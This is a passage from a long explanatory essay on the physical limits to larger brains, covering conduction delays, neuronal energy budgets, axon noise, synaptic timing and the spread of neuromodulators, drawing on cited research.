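The same problem affects conduction speed. Nerve conduction speeds in the Dutch twins' arms typically differed from the average by about 6%. A brain with ten times the volume would be 2.15 times as wide, so signals would take more than twice as long to cross it if its axons were unchanged. The weak correlation among people, whose delays are nearly equal, cannot rule out serious harm from a delay that large, and even a strong correlation would not have proved such harm. Genes, nutrition and health may also affect both the brain and test scores, in which case even the 4 points would overstate the effect of extra tissue alone.

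### When myelin is damaged

Disease can slow signals far more than ordinary differences between people do. In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks myelin in the brain and spinal cord, and signals in the damaged axons slow down or stop. Doctors use the P100, the wave that Reed and Jensen timed, to help diagnose the disease. After an attack on the optic nerve, the P100 often arrives tens of milliseconds late. The delay usually remains even if the patient can again read an eye chart as well as before, so the slowed signals still carry most of the information.

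Many patients also think more slowly. They match fewer symbols to numbers in 90 seconds than healthy people do, but their vocabulary and general knowledge tend to hold up better. In a 1999 experiment by Heath Demaree, John DeLuca and colleagues, patients needed more time than healthy people to process information, but performed about as well when given enough. Ageing may also affect speed and intelligence differently. A 2007 study by Patrick Rabbitt and colleagues, cited in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, found that damage to white matter accounts for all of the age-related decline in speed but not for the decline in intelligence.

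Multiple sclerosis does not isolate the effect of slow conduction, however, because it also destroys axons and shrinks grey matter. Many patients have memory problems that extra time does not fix. Fatigue, depression and medication can also slow thinking, and weak hands or unsteady eyes lower scores on timed tests even if thought is unaffected. Some of the slowing may therefore have causes other than conduction, and cell death may explain part of the lost ability.

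The damage in multiple sclerosis also delays some signals but not others, so inputs that used to reach a neuron together now arrive at different times, in a brain that learned its skills with the old timing. In a healthy brain of ten times the volume, signals would travel farther throughout, and the brain would develop with those delays from the start. The effects of multiple sclerosis may therefore be worse than those of the longer delays in a large brain.

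## The food budget of an ape and the running cost of neurons

A blue whale could feed a brain ten times as heavy as its own with about 4% of its energy. Apes have much less to spare, because they spend most of the day finding and chewing food that yields few calories. In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) argue that this is why the largest apes do not have the largest brains. A gorilla can weigh three times as much as a person but has fewer than half as many neurons.

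### How many neurons an ape can feed

Larger primates take in food faster. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel compared 11 species, from marmosets to gorillas, and estimated that for each hour of feeding a primate of M kilograms gains about

25.4 × M^0.526 kilocalories

Kleiber's law, the rule of thumb already applied to the blue whale, puts the energy that the primate's body uses in a day at

70 × M^0.75 kilocalories

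The model adds the brain's energy use separately, at 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. This value comes from *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, in which Herculano-Houzel found that the energy use of rodent and primate brains rises in direct proportion to their number of neurons. Dividing an animal's total daily energy use by the energy it gains per hour of feeding gives the hours it must feed each day. The figures below assume that *Homo erectus*, an early human species, weighed 60 kilograms.

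| | Body mass (kg) | Neurons (billions) | Gain per hour (kcal) | Daily cost of body (kcal) | Daily cost of neurons (kcal) | Hours of feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 125 | 33 | 321 | 2,612 | 200 | 8.8 |
| *Homo erectus* | 60 | 62 | 218 | 1,509 | 372 | 8.6 |
| Modern human on raw food | 70 | 86 | 237 | 1,694 | 516 | 9.3 |

The body's energy needs grow faster with its mass than its energy intake does. Even with no brain to feed, a primate that ate for 10 hours a day, the most that gorillas manage, could not weigh more than 313 kilograms. A very small ape, however, eats too slowly to support many neurons. For any given feeding time, an intermediate body mass therefore leaves the most energy for the brain. An ape that feeds for 8 hours a day can support the most neurons, 53 billion, at 24 kilograms. With 10 hours of feeding, the maximum is 113 billion neurons at 64 kilograms.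 Above these masses, a heavier ape can support fewer neurons.

In this model, an ape that feeds for 8 hours a day cannot have as many neurons as a human, whatever its body size. A gorilla needs only about 37 minutes of feeding a day to fuel its neurons. But for its brain to make up 2% of its body mass, as ours does, it would need another 122 billion neurons and another 2 hours and 12 minutes of feeding a day.

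The model's feeding times for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans match those that field researchers have recorded. This is only weak evidence for the model, although Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel treat it as support. They estimated hourly energy gain by dividing each species' predicted energy needs by its recorded feeding time, not by measuring what the animals ate, so using that gain to calculate feeding times was bound to roughly reproduce the recorded ones. The formula also describes a particular diet and does not apply to mammals in general, since it implies that a 100-tonne blue whale would need to feed for 36 hours a day.

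Apes' behaviour is better evidence that they are short of time. Gorillas feed for almost 8 hours on an average day, and after long rain they make up for lost feeding time by resting less. Orangutans lose weight when food is scarce. Those in Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller braincases than those in Sumatra.

### Cooking, meat and tools

If great apes can rarely feed for more than 8 hours a day, *Homo erectus* and later humans could not have lived on an ape's diet. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that cooking probably solved the problem, as the anthropologist Richard Wrangham had proposed. Cooked food is easier to chew and digest, so it yields more calories per hour. Cooking would also have given early humans more time for hunting and social life, in which extra neurons could be useful.

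In the model, though, *Homo erectus* needed only 8% more calories per hour than an ape of the same weight would get to manage on 8 hours of feeding, and modern humans need only 17% more. Cooking could have provided that, but so could better food or tools. National Geographic raised a similar objection in 2012, pointing out that gorillas eat many low-calorie leaves and that a shift to meat and fat might explain larger human brains without cooking.

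Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, developed this objection with a similar model. They raised the coefficient in Kleiber's law from 70 to 103 to allow for moderate exercise, and made the energy gained per hour of food gathering depend on diet quality instead of body mass. At 500 kilocalories per hour, a 70-kilogram human with 100 billion neurons would need to gather food for about 6 hours a day. Present-day hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza of Tanzania gain between 430 and 1,000 kilocalories per hour, but they cook, so we can't infer from these figures how much energy early humans got from raw food.

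Cornélio and colleagues also doubt that diet forces a trade-off between body size and brain size, but they give an example of one. On the same amount of food, a gorilla that weighed 100 kilograms instead of 110 could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion. By the 2012 formulas, it would gain only about 6 billion neurons, because a lighter ape also eats more slowly. The two models therefore disagree more about how much body mass an ape must give up for extra neurons than about whether it must give up any.

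The timing of the first known fires also counts against cooking as the original cause. *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.8 million years ago, but the earliest clear evidence of controlled fire, from a site in Israel, is about 790,000 years old. In the fossils that Cornélio and colleagues reviewed, brain volume rose steadily over some 4 million years, with no jump when fire appeared. Cooking could have started before the earliest clear evidence, since old campfires may have left few traces, but to explain *Homo erectus* it must have started about a million years before.

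The team also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days. The two groups' weights changed by similar amounts, although the mice on cooked beef ate more. An earlier experiment had found that mice gained more energy from cooked meat and tubers than from raw. Feeding beef to mice for four days cannot show how cooking affected human ancestors, particularly as the new experiment did not include tubers.

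People escaped the limit long ago, which matters more for the question of larger brains than which change in diet came first. At the same energy use per neuron, a second set of 86 billion neurons would need 516 kilocalories a day, about as much as a modest meal provides.

### Where a neuron's energy goes

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it splits. Neurons use most of their ATP to move ions. A pulse lets sodium into the cell and potassium out, and pumps in the membrane must reverse this. Each pump cycle splits one ATP molecule, pushes three sodium ions out and brings two potassium ions in. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) reports that one pulse barely changes the concentrations, but many in a short time can change them considerably because the pumps are slow. A silent neuron also needs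 its pumps, because ions constantly leak through the membrane.

Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, estimated how a rat's cortex uses energy for signalling when its neurons fire four times a second on average. Reversing the effects of transmitter on the receiving cells takes half of this energy, pulses take 21%, maintaining the resting voltage takes 20%, and releasing and recycling transmitter takes 9%. Upkeep, such as replacing proteins and transporting materials along axons, is separate from signalling and accounts for about a quarter of all the energy used in rodent grey matter and perhaps half in the whole brain.

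Earlier energy budgets put the share for pulses at 47%. They relied on measurements from the squid's giant axon, which lets in four times as much sodium as a pulse needs. Neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 1.24 times the minimum, so evolution has left little room to reduce the energy each pulse uses.

Extra synapses use a lot of energy. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) calculates that an average synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second. This figure stays nearly constant as a brain matures, even though the number of synapses rises and falls. Making each synapse more precise may also take more energy, and *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (2026) models how energy budgets could limit that precision.

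*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) simulates a network that reorganises its connections during a sleep-like phase. Its energy budget has separate terms for firing pulses and for maintaining the learned synapses that store memories. The paper puts the power available as ATP to the grey matter of the human cortex at 3.09 watts, or about 0.2 billionths of a watt for each of its 16.3 billion neurons.

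White matter appears to use less energy per litre than grey matter. A 2025 study mapped mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, in a human brain cut into 703 cubes. Grey matter had over 50% more mitochondria than white matter, according to ZME Science's *Scientists Sawed a Human Brain Into 703 Cubes*. Larger brains have a higher proportion of white matter, so their energy use per litre may rise more slowly than it would if all tissue used the same amount of energy.

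### The cost of communication and computation

These budgets divide energy by cellular process, but Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided it by function. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

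The ratio depends on how one defines computation and communication. The commentary *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) describes communication as moving information without transforming it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as turning an input into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as a small estimator, which predicts something from its inputs and expresses the result in the time between its pulses. *Brain power* explains that, under this definition, the energy used for computation is the energy needed to restore the ions that flow through excitatory synapses between one pulse and the next. The energy used for communication includes what neurons spend on producing pulses, maintaining the resting voltage of axons and recycling the packets that hold transmitter.

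This division is hard to reconcile with the rat budget. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of signalling energy to the receiving side of synapses, where the excitatory currents flow. If all of that counted as computation, computation and communication would use about the same amount of energy. Balasubramanian counts most of the effects that pulses have on receiving cells as communication, which brings the budgets closer together but leaves the boundary between computation and communication unclear. The factor of 35 is best treated as the result of one accounting method. Levy and Calvert also estimate that building synapses uses 27% of the cortex's power, so a substantial part of the budget supports learning.

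Computer chips have a similar imbalance. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a chip may use about 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two numbers from memory as to add them. Replacing neurons with electronic parts would therefore not eliminate the energy needed for communication.

A pulse takes more energy to travel down a longer axon, and in a bare axon of a given thickness, that energy rises in proportion to length. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculates that a pulse in the human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat's, because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. Yet a gram of human cortex uses sugar only a third as fast as a gram of rat cortex. Lennie concludes that far fewer human neurons are active at any moment.

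### Why most neurons are quiet

A neuron can fire a hundred times a second or more, but the brain could not afford this for all its neurons at once. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts the cost of a pulse, including its effects on other cells, at about 10⁻¹⁰ joules. If the brain spent its entire 20 watts on pulses, it could afford

20 / 10⁻¹⁰ = 200 billion pulses per second

or a little over two per second for each of its 86 billion neurons. In reality, much of the energy goes on resting voltages and upkeep.

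Lennie did the calculation in more detail for the cortex. Restoring the ions after pulses takes about 13% of the cortex's energy. Each pulse uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, so the cortex can support an average of 0.16 pulses per second per neuron, or one every six seconds. If a strong signal is 10 pulses in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any given time, with the rest silent.

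Other estimates are much higher. Samuel Wang, whose team measured axons in mammals from shrews to whales, puts the average at about 7 pulses per second. By Lennie's energy figures, a cortex that active would use nearly three times as much energy as the whole brain does. Part of the gap may arise because electrodes find active neurons more easily than quiet ones. Lennie's estimate of 0.16 is probably also too low. It relies on an old, squid-based figure for the energy each pulse uses, but correcting this raises the estimate only to about 0.22, because synapses use most of the energy. Lennie's own calculation gives 0.94 if several other assumptions are changed so that pulses use less energy. A later energy budget that combines cell measurements with brain scans suggests about 1.2 pulses per second for the awake human cortex, around a quarter of the rate in rats.

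The estimates differ more than fortyfold, but even the highest is far below what a single neuron can do. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest, a difference of about 1 watt. The brain cannot greatly raise its total activity for a difficult problem, so it has to direct its limited energy to the regions that need it most. Lennie suggests that this is one reason people need selective attention.

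A brain can make use of most of its neurons even if few are active at once, because different small groups can represent many different things. Lennie cites models in which a code carries the most information per unit of energy when between 1% and 4% of neurons are active. More neurons would allow more possible groups, even if the number active at once did not grow.

### Why smaller neurons are no escape

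Smaller neurons would shorten distances and reduce the area of membrane that each pulse has to recharge, but chance openings of ion channels make very thin axons noisy. The current through one open channel barely changes the voltage in a thick axon, but in a very thin one it meets more resistance and can raise the voltage enough to open neighbouring channels, starting a pulse without input from another neuron.

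Laughlin's lower limit on axon thickness comes from computer simulations, since recording from such fine fibres is difficult. In *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (2002), Faisal and Laughlin simulated a bare axon in which each channel behaves randomly, and Faisal, White and Laughlin used this approach in 2005 to compare species. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes a passage reporting that false pulses became common below a diameter of 0.15 micrometres in mammalian cortical axons and 0.2 micrometres in squid axons. The two values are close even though the axons differ in many ways, which suggests that changing their chemistry would not move the limit far.

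The journal note *Axon size matters* explains that the rate of false pulses rises exponentially as an axon gets thinner. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce six false pulses a second, enough to drown out the signal in a single fibre, because the average rate of true pulses is only about one per second. A receiving neuron could average over many fibres, but then the brain would need more axons to carry the same message.

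Noise begins to matter before this point. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* finds that axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres conduct pulses reliably. The bare axons within grey matter are only 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres thick, and Karbowski notes that their thickness does not seem to change with brain size. Evolution has therefore already thinned them to within a factor of two of the limit.

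Thinning axons further would also slow the brain down. Axons fill about a third of the cortex in mice and cats. Halving their thickness would free about a quarter of the cortex's volume and shorten every distance by 9%. But signals in bare axons would travel 29% to 50% more slowly, depending on whether speed is proportional to the square root of thickness or to thickness itself. Even over the shorter distances, they would take roughly 30% to 80% longer to arrive.

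Halving the dimensions of every part of the cortex would do better, since eight times as many neurons would fit in the same space, but it may be impossible for other reasons. Synapses have about the same average size in all the mammals Karbowski compared, which suggests that smaller ones work less well. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* simulated single compartments, which are simplified models of a neuron's body, and found more than 10 false pulses a second at diameters below 5 micrometres, and 30 below 2. Such small compartments also seemed to have too little room for the mitochondria needed to power their pulses.

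### Tissue fed by a machine

Most of these energy constraints would be different for brain tissue in a tank. Lennie cites an estimate that the human brain uses about 77 milligrams of sugar a minute, which works out to 111 grams a day. A brain with ten times as many neurons, each using the same amount of sugar as a human neuron, would need about 1.1 kilograms a day, which a machine could easily supply.

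The limits of pregnancy, birth and childhood would disappear too. The brain may use as much as 87% of a newborn's resting energy, rather than 65%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which gives 44% for a five-year-old. Someone has to provide this energy until the child can feed itself. According to the maternal energy hypothesis, the energy a mother can supply before birth also limits how large her offspring's brain can grow.

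A machine could not remove the noise in thin axons, because it comes from the ion channels themselves. An engineer might design channels that let through less current or open by accident less often, but nobody has shown how far this could lower the limit. With existing neurons, the noise restricts how many fit into a litre of tissue, but not the total volume of tissue.

Extra sugar would let neurons fire more often only if the tissue had enough blood vessels and mitochondria to use it and could get rid of the extra heat. If each neuron instead had only its normal energy supply, a larger brain would have to fire more slowly. A brain of ten times the volume has axons about 2.15 times as long, and if the total energy used by a pulse rose in proportion, each neuron could fire a little less than half as often. The whole brain would still produce about 4.6 times as many pulses per second as ours.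 This probably overstates the loss, because much of a pulse's energy is used at synapses and need not rise with distance. Energy limits would then reduce the gain from each added neuron but not eliminate it.

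## Chemical signals at synapses and across the whole brain

At most synapses, an electrical signal has to become a chemical one and then an electrical one again before the next neuron can respond. Supplying the brain with unlimited sugar would not make its synapses faster. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, are chemicals that act on whole regions at once. They change the way many neurons respond to their other inputs, over seconds or longer. A very large brain would have to spread them through all of its tissue.

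### Crossing a synapse

The end of an axon holds tiny packets of transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal. Purves, Augustine and colleagues (2018), in *Neuroscience*, describe how an arriving pulse opens calcium channels there. Calcium is about ten thousand times more concentrated outside the cell than inside, so it rushes in and makes some packets fuse with the outer membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter spreads across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell, which opens or closes ion channels and shifts the cell's voltage. Enzymes and neighbouring cells then clear the transmitter away.

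The release itself is very quick. Sabatini and Regehr (1996), in *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain*, recorded from both sides of synapses in the rat cerebellum. At body temperature, current began in the receiving cell 0.15 milliseconds after the start of the pulse, and the packets fused with the membrane 0.06 milliseconds after calcium entered. A simulation of the release of glutamate, a common transmitter, in *Neurexin-3 subsynaptic densities are spatially distinct from Neurexin-1* assumes that a packet contains 3,000 molecules and takes 0.2 milliseconds to empty. The gap is about 20 nanometres wide, and a molecule crosses it in less than a microsecond, so crossing it adds almost nothing to the delay.

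Different types of glutamate receptor respond at different speeds. *Computational reconstitution of spine calcium transients from individual proteins* simulated a trial in which AMPA receptors were most active about 0.2 milliseconds after glutamate release, and NMDA receptors after about 17 milliseconds. In recordings from hippocampal neurons in *Ligand-Dependent Opening of the Multiple AMPA Receptor Conductance States*, the current through AMPA receptors took about 0.5 milliseconds to rise from 20% to 80% of its peak. *Approaches and Limitations in the Investigation of Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity* reports that after release, the glutamate concentration falls by almost two thirds every 1.2 milliseconds.

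Estimates of the total delay at a synapse range from 0.5 milliseconds, in Thagard's *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), to 2 milliseconds, in Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick's *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*. The receiving cell's response lasts much longer. Wang's *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains* (2004) gives a delay of about 1 millisecond and a resulting change in voltage lasting 10 to 100 milliseconds.

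This long response matters because a single input rarely makes a neuron fire. A typical neuron has about 10,000 synapses, but a pulse from one other cell raises its voltage by only about 1 millivolt, according to *Synaptic Transmission in the Central Nervous System*. If the voltage must rise by 15 millivolts for the neuron to fire, the effects of at least 15 such inputs have to overlap. The neuron can fire within a few milliseconds if the inputs arrive together, but it may need tens of milliseconds if they are spread out. One step of neural processing can therefore take from about 1 to 100 milliseconds, and the chemical crossing accounts for only the first millisecond or two.

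### What electrical synapses cannot do

Some neurons are connected by electrical synapses, which are faster than chemical ones. Protein channels join the insides of the two cells, and current flows directly from one to the other. Purves and colleagues give a delay of less than 0.1 milliseconds for one in the crayfish, where such synapses form part of a circuit for escaping predators. Thagard gives a few microseconds. Electrical synapses are also more reliable. *Function and Plasticity of Electrical Synapses in the Mammalian Brain* explains that they transmit every time, whereas a pulse at a chemical synapse sometimes releases no transmitter.

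Electrical synapses are a small minority in the human brain, partly because they cannot amplify a signal. The current comes entirely from the sending cell, so a small axon ending has little effect on a large neuron. At a chemical synapse, the transmitter only opens channels in the receiving cell, and the ion concentration differences that this cell maintains drive the current. A few thousand transmitter molecules can therefore control a much larger flow of ions.

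Chemical synapses can also reverse a signal. A transmitter excites or inhibits a cell depending on which ions pass through the channels it opens, so a pulse in one neuron can make another less likely to fire. An electrical synapse transmits both rises and falls in voltage, but it cannot turn a rise into a fall. A network built only from electrical synapses would have difficulty with any task in which evidence for one conclusion must count against another.

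Learning is a less clear advantage of chemical synapses. Cochrane and colleagues attribute all the brain's learning to changes in these synapses, and therefore estimate that learning and intelligence slow its processing about tenfold. But electrical synapses change too. *Adaptive neural information processing with dynamical electrical synapses* cites experiments in which repeated stimulation strengthened them in goldfish and weakened them in the rat thalamus. Chemical synapses may still allow more varied learning, since both transmitter release and receptors can change.

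Even perfect electrical synapses would speed up a large brain only slightly. They would save about 1 millisecond per step, while a signal on a typical axon takes about 25 milliseconds to cross between the human hemispheres. The receiving cell would still need time to add up its inputs.

### How far a chemical can spread

Transmitter crosses the gap by diffusion. Molecules collide with their neighbours and wander at random, constantly doubling back, so the time they need grows with the square of the distance:

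t = x² / 6D

Here x is the distance and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly a substance spreads. *Moderate AMPA receptor clustering on the nanoscale can efficiently potentiate synaptic current* uses 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second for glutamate in the gap. The times below are based on D = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second.

| Distance | Time to diffuse |
|---|---|
| 20 nanometres (the gap at a synapse) | 0.2 microseconds |
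| 1 micrometre | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 20 micrometres | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 millimetre | 9 minutes |
| 10 centimetres | 64 days |
| 1 metre | 18 years |

Chemicals diffuse across a synapse almost instantly, but diffusion is too slow to be useful across a whole brain. A nerve signal travelling at 3.9 metres per second, the median speed measured in living people, covers 10 centimetres in 26 milliseconds, about 200 million times as fast as diffusion would.

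Chemical signals spread even less readily in real tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a brain in software, note that the spaces between cells average only about 20 nanometres across. Molecules have to wind through these gaps, which slows the large ones. Cells also remove many chemicals soon after their release. In a simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, neurons could detect the dopamine from a single release up to 20 micrometres away, and half of it was gone after 100 milliseconds. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that passes easily through membranes, reaches 100 to 200 micrometres.

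A chemical signal for the whole brain therefore has to travel most of the way by some means other than diffusion, such as the blood. Thagard describes loops in which neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, trigger the release of hormones from glands elsewhere in the body, and these hormones travel back and change how other neurons fire. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that blood moves at about 0.1 metres per second or less, so a hormone would need about 10 seconds or more to travel a metre. Capillaries then bring it close to every cell, so it has to diffuse only the last few tens of micrometres.

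Chemical signaling through the blood would work in a much larger brain if the capillaries stayed as dense as they are in ours. But blood delivers the same mixture everywhere, so a signal can affect one region and not another only if their receptors differ. The blood-brain barrier also keeps out many substances, including noradrenaline and dopamine, so neurons have to release those two inside the brain.

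### Supplying noradrenaline to a larger brain

Noradrenaline helps to control alertness. Only a few tens of thousands of neurons supply it to most of the human brain, and most of them sit in a small cluster in the brainstem, the locus coeruleus. Their axons branch so widely that each cell affects a vast number of others. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* counts eight chemical systems that reach widely through the brain, and suggests that this design helps to coordinate many circuits in response to a threat.

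A rough calculation shows how much fibre such a system needs. Suppose that 40,000 neurons supply a brain of 1.4 litres, and that noradrenaline, like dopamine in the simulation, acts up to 20 micrometres from its release. Each length of axon then serves a tube of tissue 20 micrometres in radius. To reach everything, the total length must be about

0.0014 m³ / (π × (0.00002 m)²) ≈ 1,100 km

or 28 metres for each neuron. The true figure is lower if noradrenaline acts at a greater distance or if some tissue goes without. Even at a thickness of 1 micrometre, all this fibre would fill less than 1 cubic centimetre.

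A brain of ten times the volume would need ten times as much noradrenaline axon. If it still had only 40,000 noradrenaline neurons, each would have to build and maintain 280 metres of axon, which might be more than a single cell could support. With 400,000, each axon would branch about as much as before and travel somewhat farther from the brainstem. These neurons would be a negligible share of the brain's 860 billion. This arithmetic suggests no hard cap, as long as the noradrenaline neurons multiply along with the rest.

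Distance would affect the timing more than the supply. Most noradrenaline axons are thin and have no myelin. As a rule of thumb, a bare fibre 0.8 micrometres thick carries signals at 0.6 metres per second, so a signal takes a quarter of a second to travel 15 centimetres. The equivalent journey would take about half a second in a brain of ten times the volume and 2.5 seconds in one ten times as wide. Even the longest of these delays would hardly matter for a change of mood or a gradual rise in alertness, but in sudden danger it would leave distant regions alert only after the time to act had passed.

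An engineer could shorten the delay by placing several clusters of noradrenaline neurons around the brain and connecting them with fast axons. The clusters would also have to fire at about the same time. Hormone-releasing neurons in the hypothalamus do this on a small scale through electrical synapses, which require the cells to touch. Distant clusters would need axons to synchronize them.

Some chemical supplies also have to travel along the axon. Neurons make many transmitters where they release them, but Purves and colleagues explain that the cell body makes neuropeptides, a large family of slower-acting signals, which are then transported to the axon's end. The fastest transport covers about 40 centimetres a day, so a packet would need about 7 hours to travel 12 centimetres and three days to travel 1.2 metres. A larger brain could cope by keeping bigger stocks at the axon's end, but would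 be slow to replace them after heavy use.

### The energy cost of neuromodulation

Neuromodulators may also make brain tissue use more energy. Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, scanned 30 healthy people with a machine that measured sugar use and brain activity at the same time. For each of about 12,000 points in the cortex, they added up how strongly its activity rose and fell together with activity elsewhere. Points with higher totals generally used more sugar.

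Some regions used more sugar than their links predicted. Most were in frontal and parietal networks that support memory, reading and other complex abilities, while regions for the senses and movement tended to use less than predicted. Castrillon and colleagues report that signalling in the frontal and parietal networks uses up to 67% more energy. This figure compares the extremes, since regional sugar use differed from the prediction by up to 25% of the average in either direction, and 125 is 67% more than 75.

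The team looked for a cause by comparing this pattern with gene activity in six donated brains and with published maps of 19 receptors and transporters. Regions that used more energy had more activity in genes for the slow type of receptor that neuromodulators act on. Together, the receptor maps accounted for 86% of the variation in energy use across the cortex. Castrillon and colleagues think the energy powers the chain of reactions that a neuromodulator sets off inside a cell.

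The evidence for that explanation is indirect, consisting of correlations between regions, and the maps include receptors for glutamate and GABA, the main fast transmitters. Genes for ordinary parts of synapses were also more active in the regions that use more energy, which may simply have more synapses to power. The study does not measure how much energy neuromodulation uses.

If the explanation is right, it could still matter for larger brains, because the regions that expanded most in humans compared with chimpanzees also tend to use more energy for their size, though the correlation is modest (0.30). Suppose that all the tissue added to a human brain used 25% more energy than average. A brain of ten times the volume would then use about 12 times as much energy instead of 10. However, larger brains usually use less energy per gram. Across ten mammals, sugar use per gram scales with brain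 volume to the power −0.14, which would mean 28% less per gram in a brain ten times larger. But part of that saving probably comes from more loosely packed neurons, which a designer would want to avoid. Neuromodulation seems to add a fairly small amount to a brain's energy use.

### Slow steps and long distances

Synapses do not slow down as a brain grows, because the gap stays about 20 nanometres wide and the receptors are much the same proteins. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* notes that human neurons follow the same basic principles of signalling as those of other species. Larger neurons could respond somewhat more slowly, because signals must travel farther along their input fibres, but a brain can grow by adding neurons without enlarging them.

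This makes long distances less harmful than they first appear. Suppose each step of a thought requires one neuron to respond and one signal to cross the brain. In the table, the crossing takes 25 milliseconds in a human brain and 54 in a brain of ten times the volume with the same axons. The last column shows how much of each step's time would remain if signals crossed instantly.

| Response time of the neuron (ms) | Full step, human brain (ms) | Full step, ten times the volume (ms) | Increase | Full step with instant crossing (ms) |
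|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 55 | 111% | 1 |
| 10 | 35 | 64 | 82% | 10 |
| 100 | 125 | 154 | 23% | 100 |

The larger brain takes more than twice as long as the smaller one over each step when both have fast neurons, but only about a quarter longer when both have slow neurons, which give them a much lower delay ratio.

Measurements by Lemaréchal and colleagues in epilepsy patients suggest a value between these extremes. The neurons accounted for about 27 of the 37 milliseconds before a typical response peaked, and travel accounted for the rest. At 27 milliseconds per response, a full step would take 52 milliseconds in a human brain and 81 in the larger one, an increase of just over half. However, these responses followed an artificial pulse of current, and neurons may pass on a natural signal well before the response peaks.

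The same slowness limits the benefit of faster axons. If the neurons need 27 milliseconds, replacing every axon with an optical fibre would cut a full step from 52 milliseconds to 27, and no further improvement in the wiring would help. The brain could then complete at most 37 steps in a row each second. A living brain can do more by working in parallel, but the chemistry and membranes of any brain, including a mouse's, limit its speed and prevent it from thinking thousands of times faster than ours.

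Slow responses also let a large brain combine signals that arrive at different times. In the brain with ten times the volume of ours, an input from the opposite side arrives 29 milliseconds later than in ours. A voltage change that lasts 100 milliseconds easily spans this extra delay, but one that lasts 10 milliseconds does not.

Learning has its own time limits. Thagard describes the NMDA receptor as a coincidence detector, which opens only when glutamate has bound to it and other inputs have already raised the cell's voltage. A long but constant delay need not prevent the receptor from opening, because only the signal's arrival time at the synapse matters. If two distant neurons fire at the same moment, their connections would be harder to strengthen in both directions, because each pulse might arrive after the other cell had stopped firing. A larger brain might therefore have to form such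 associations through repeated or sustained activity.

### Whether the chemistry is essential

Thagard argues that the brain's chemistry does more than pass on signals, and that purely electrical models of the brain omit part of how it computes. Proteins inside a neuron process signals before the cell fires. Hormones and nitric oxide carry signals between cells that share no synapse, and some neuropeptides act for hours or days. He concludes that computers are much further from matching the brain than estimates based on neurons and synapses imply.

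Thagard's best evidence concerns emotion. Neuromodulators strongly affect mood, and mood affects how people remember, judge and solve problems. He cites patients whose brain damage had cut links between the cortex and regions important for emotion. They made very poor decisions, although their verbal and mathematical abilities were intact. He takes this to mean that reasoning needs emotions to indicate what matters. But because the damage severed connections between regions, these cases show only that the brain needs some way to assign value to its options, not that it needs dopamine or any other particular molecule to do so.

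Thagard also tries to estimate the missing computation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's power at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Thagard instead counts proteins, about a billion in each cell. He gives their total as 10¹⁷, although a billion times 100 billion is 10²⁰. Allowing for the many cells that hormones can influence, he arrives at 10²³ calculations per second.

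The method is a bigger problem than the slip. A liver cell also contains about a billion proteins, so by this count a liver would rival a brain, yet Thagard himself says that livers have no mental properties. Most reactions in a neuron keep it alive or repair it. Only those that change which signals it sends, now or later, contribute to thinking, and nobody knows what share of the reactions do that.

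Sandberg and Bostrom ask how much detail a software copy of a brain would need. They look for a level below which fine details stop affecting the larger behaviour, which they call scale separation. Computers have such a level, since a program runs the same way whatever the exact currents in the chip. In turbulent fluids, however, small eddies can change the whole flow. They think the separation in the brain might occur at the synapse. If so, a simple rule for how each synapse changes signals and adjusts its strength would replace all of its chemistry in the copy.

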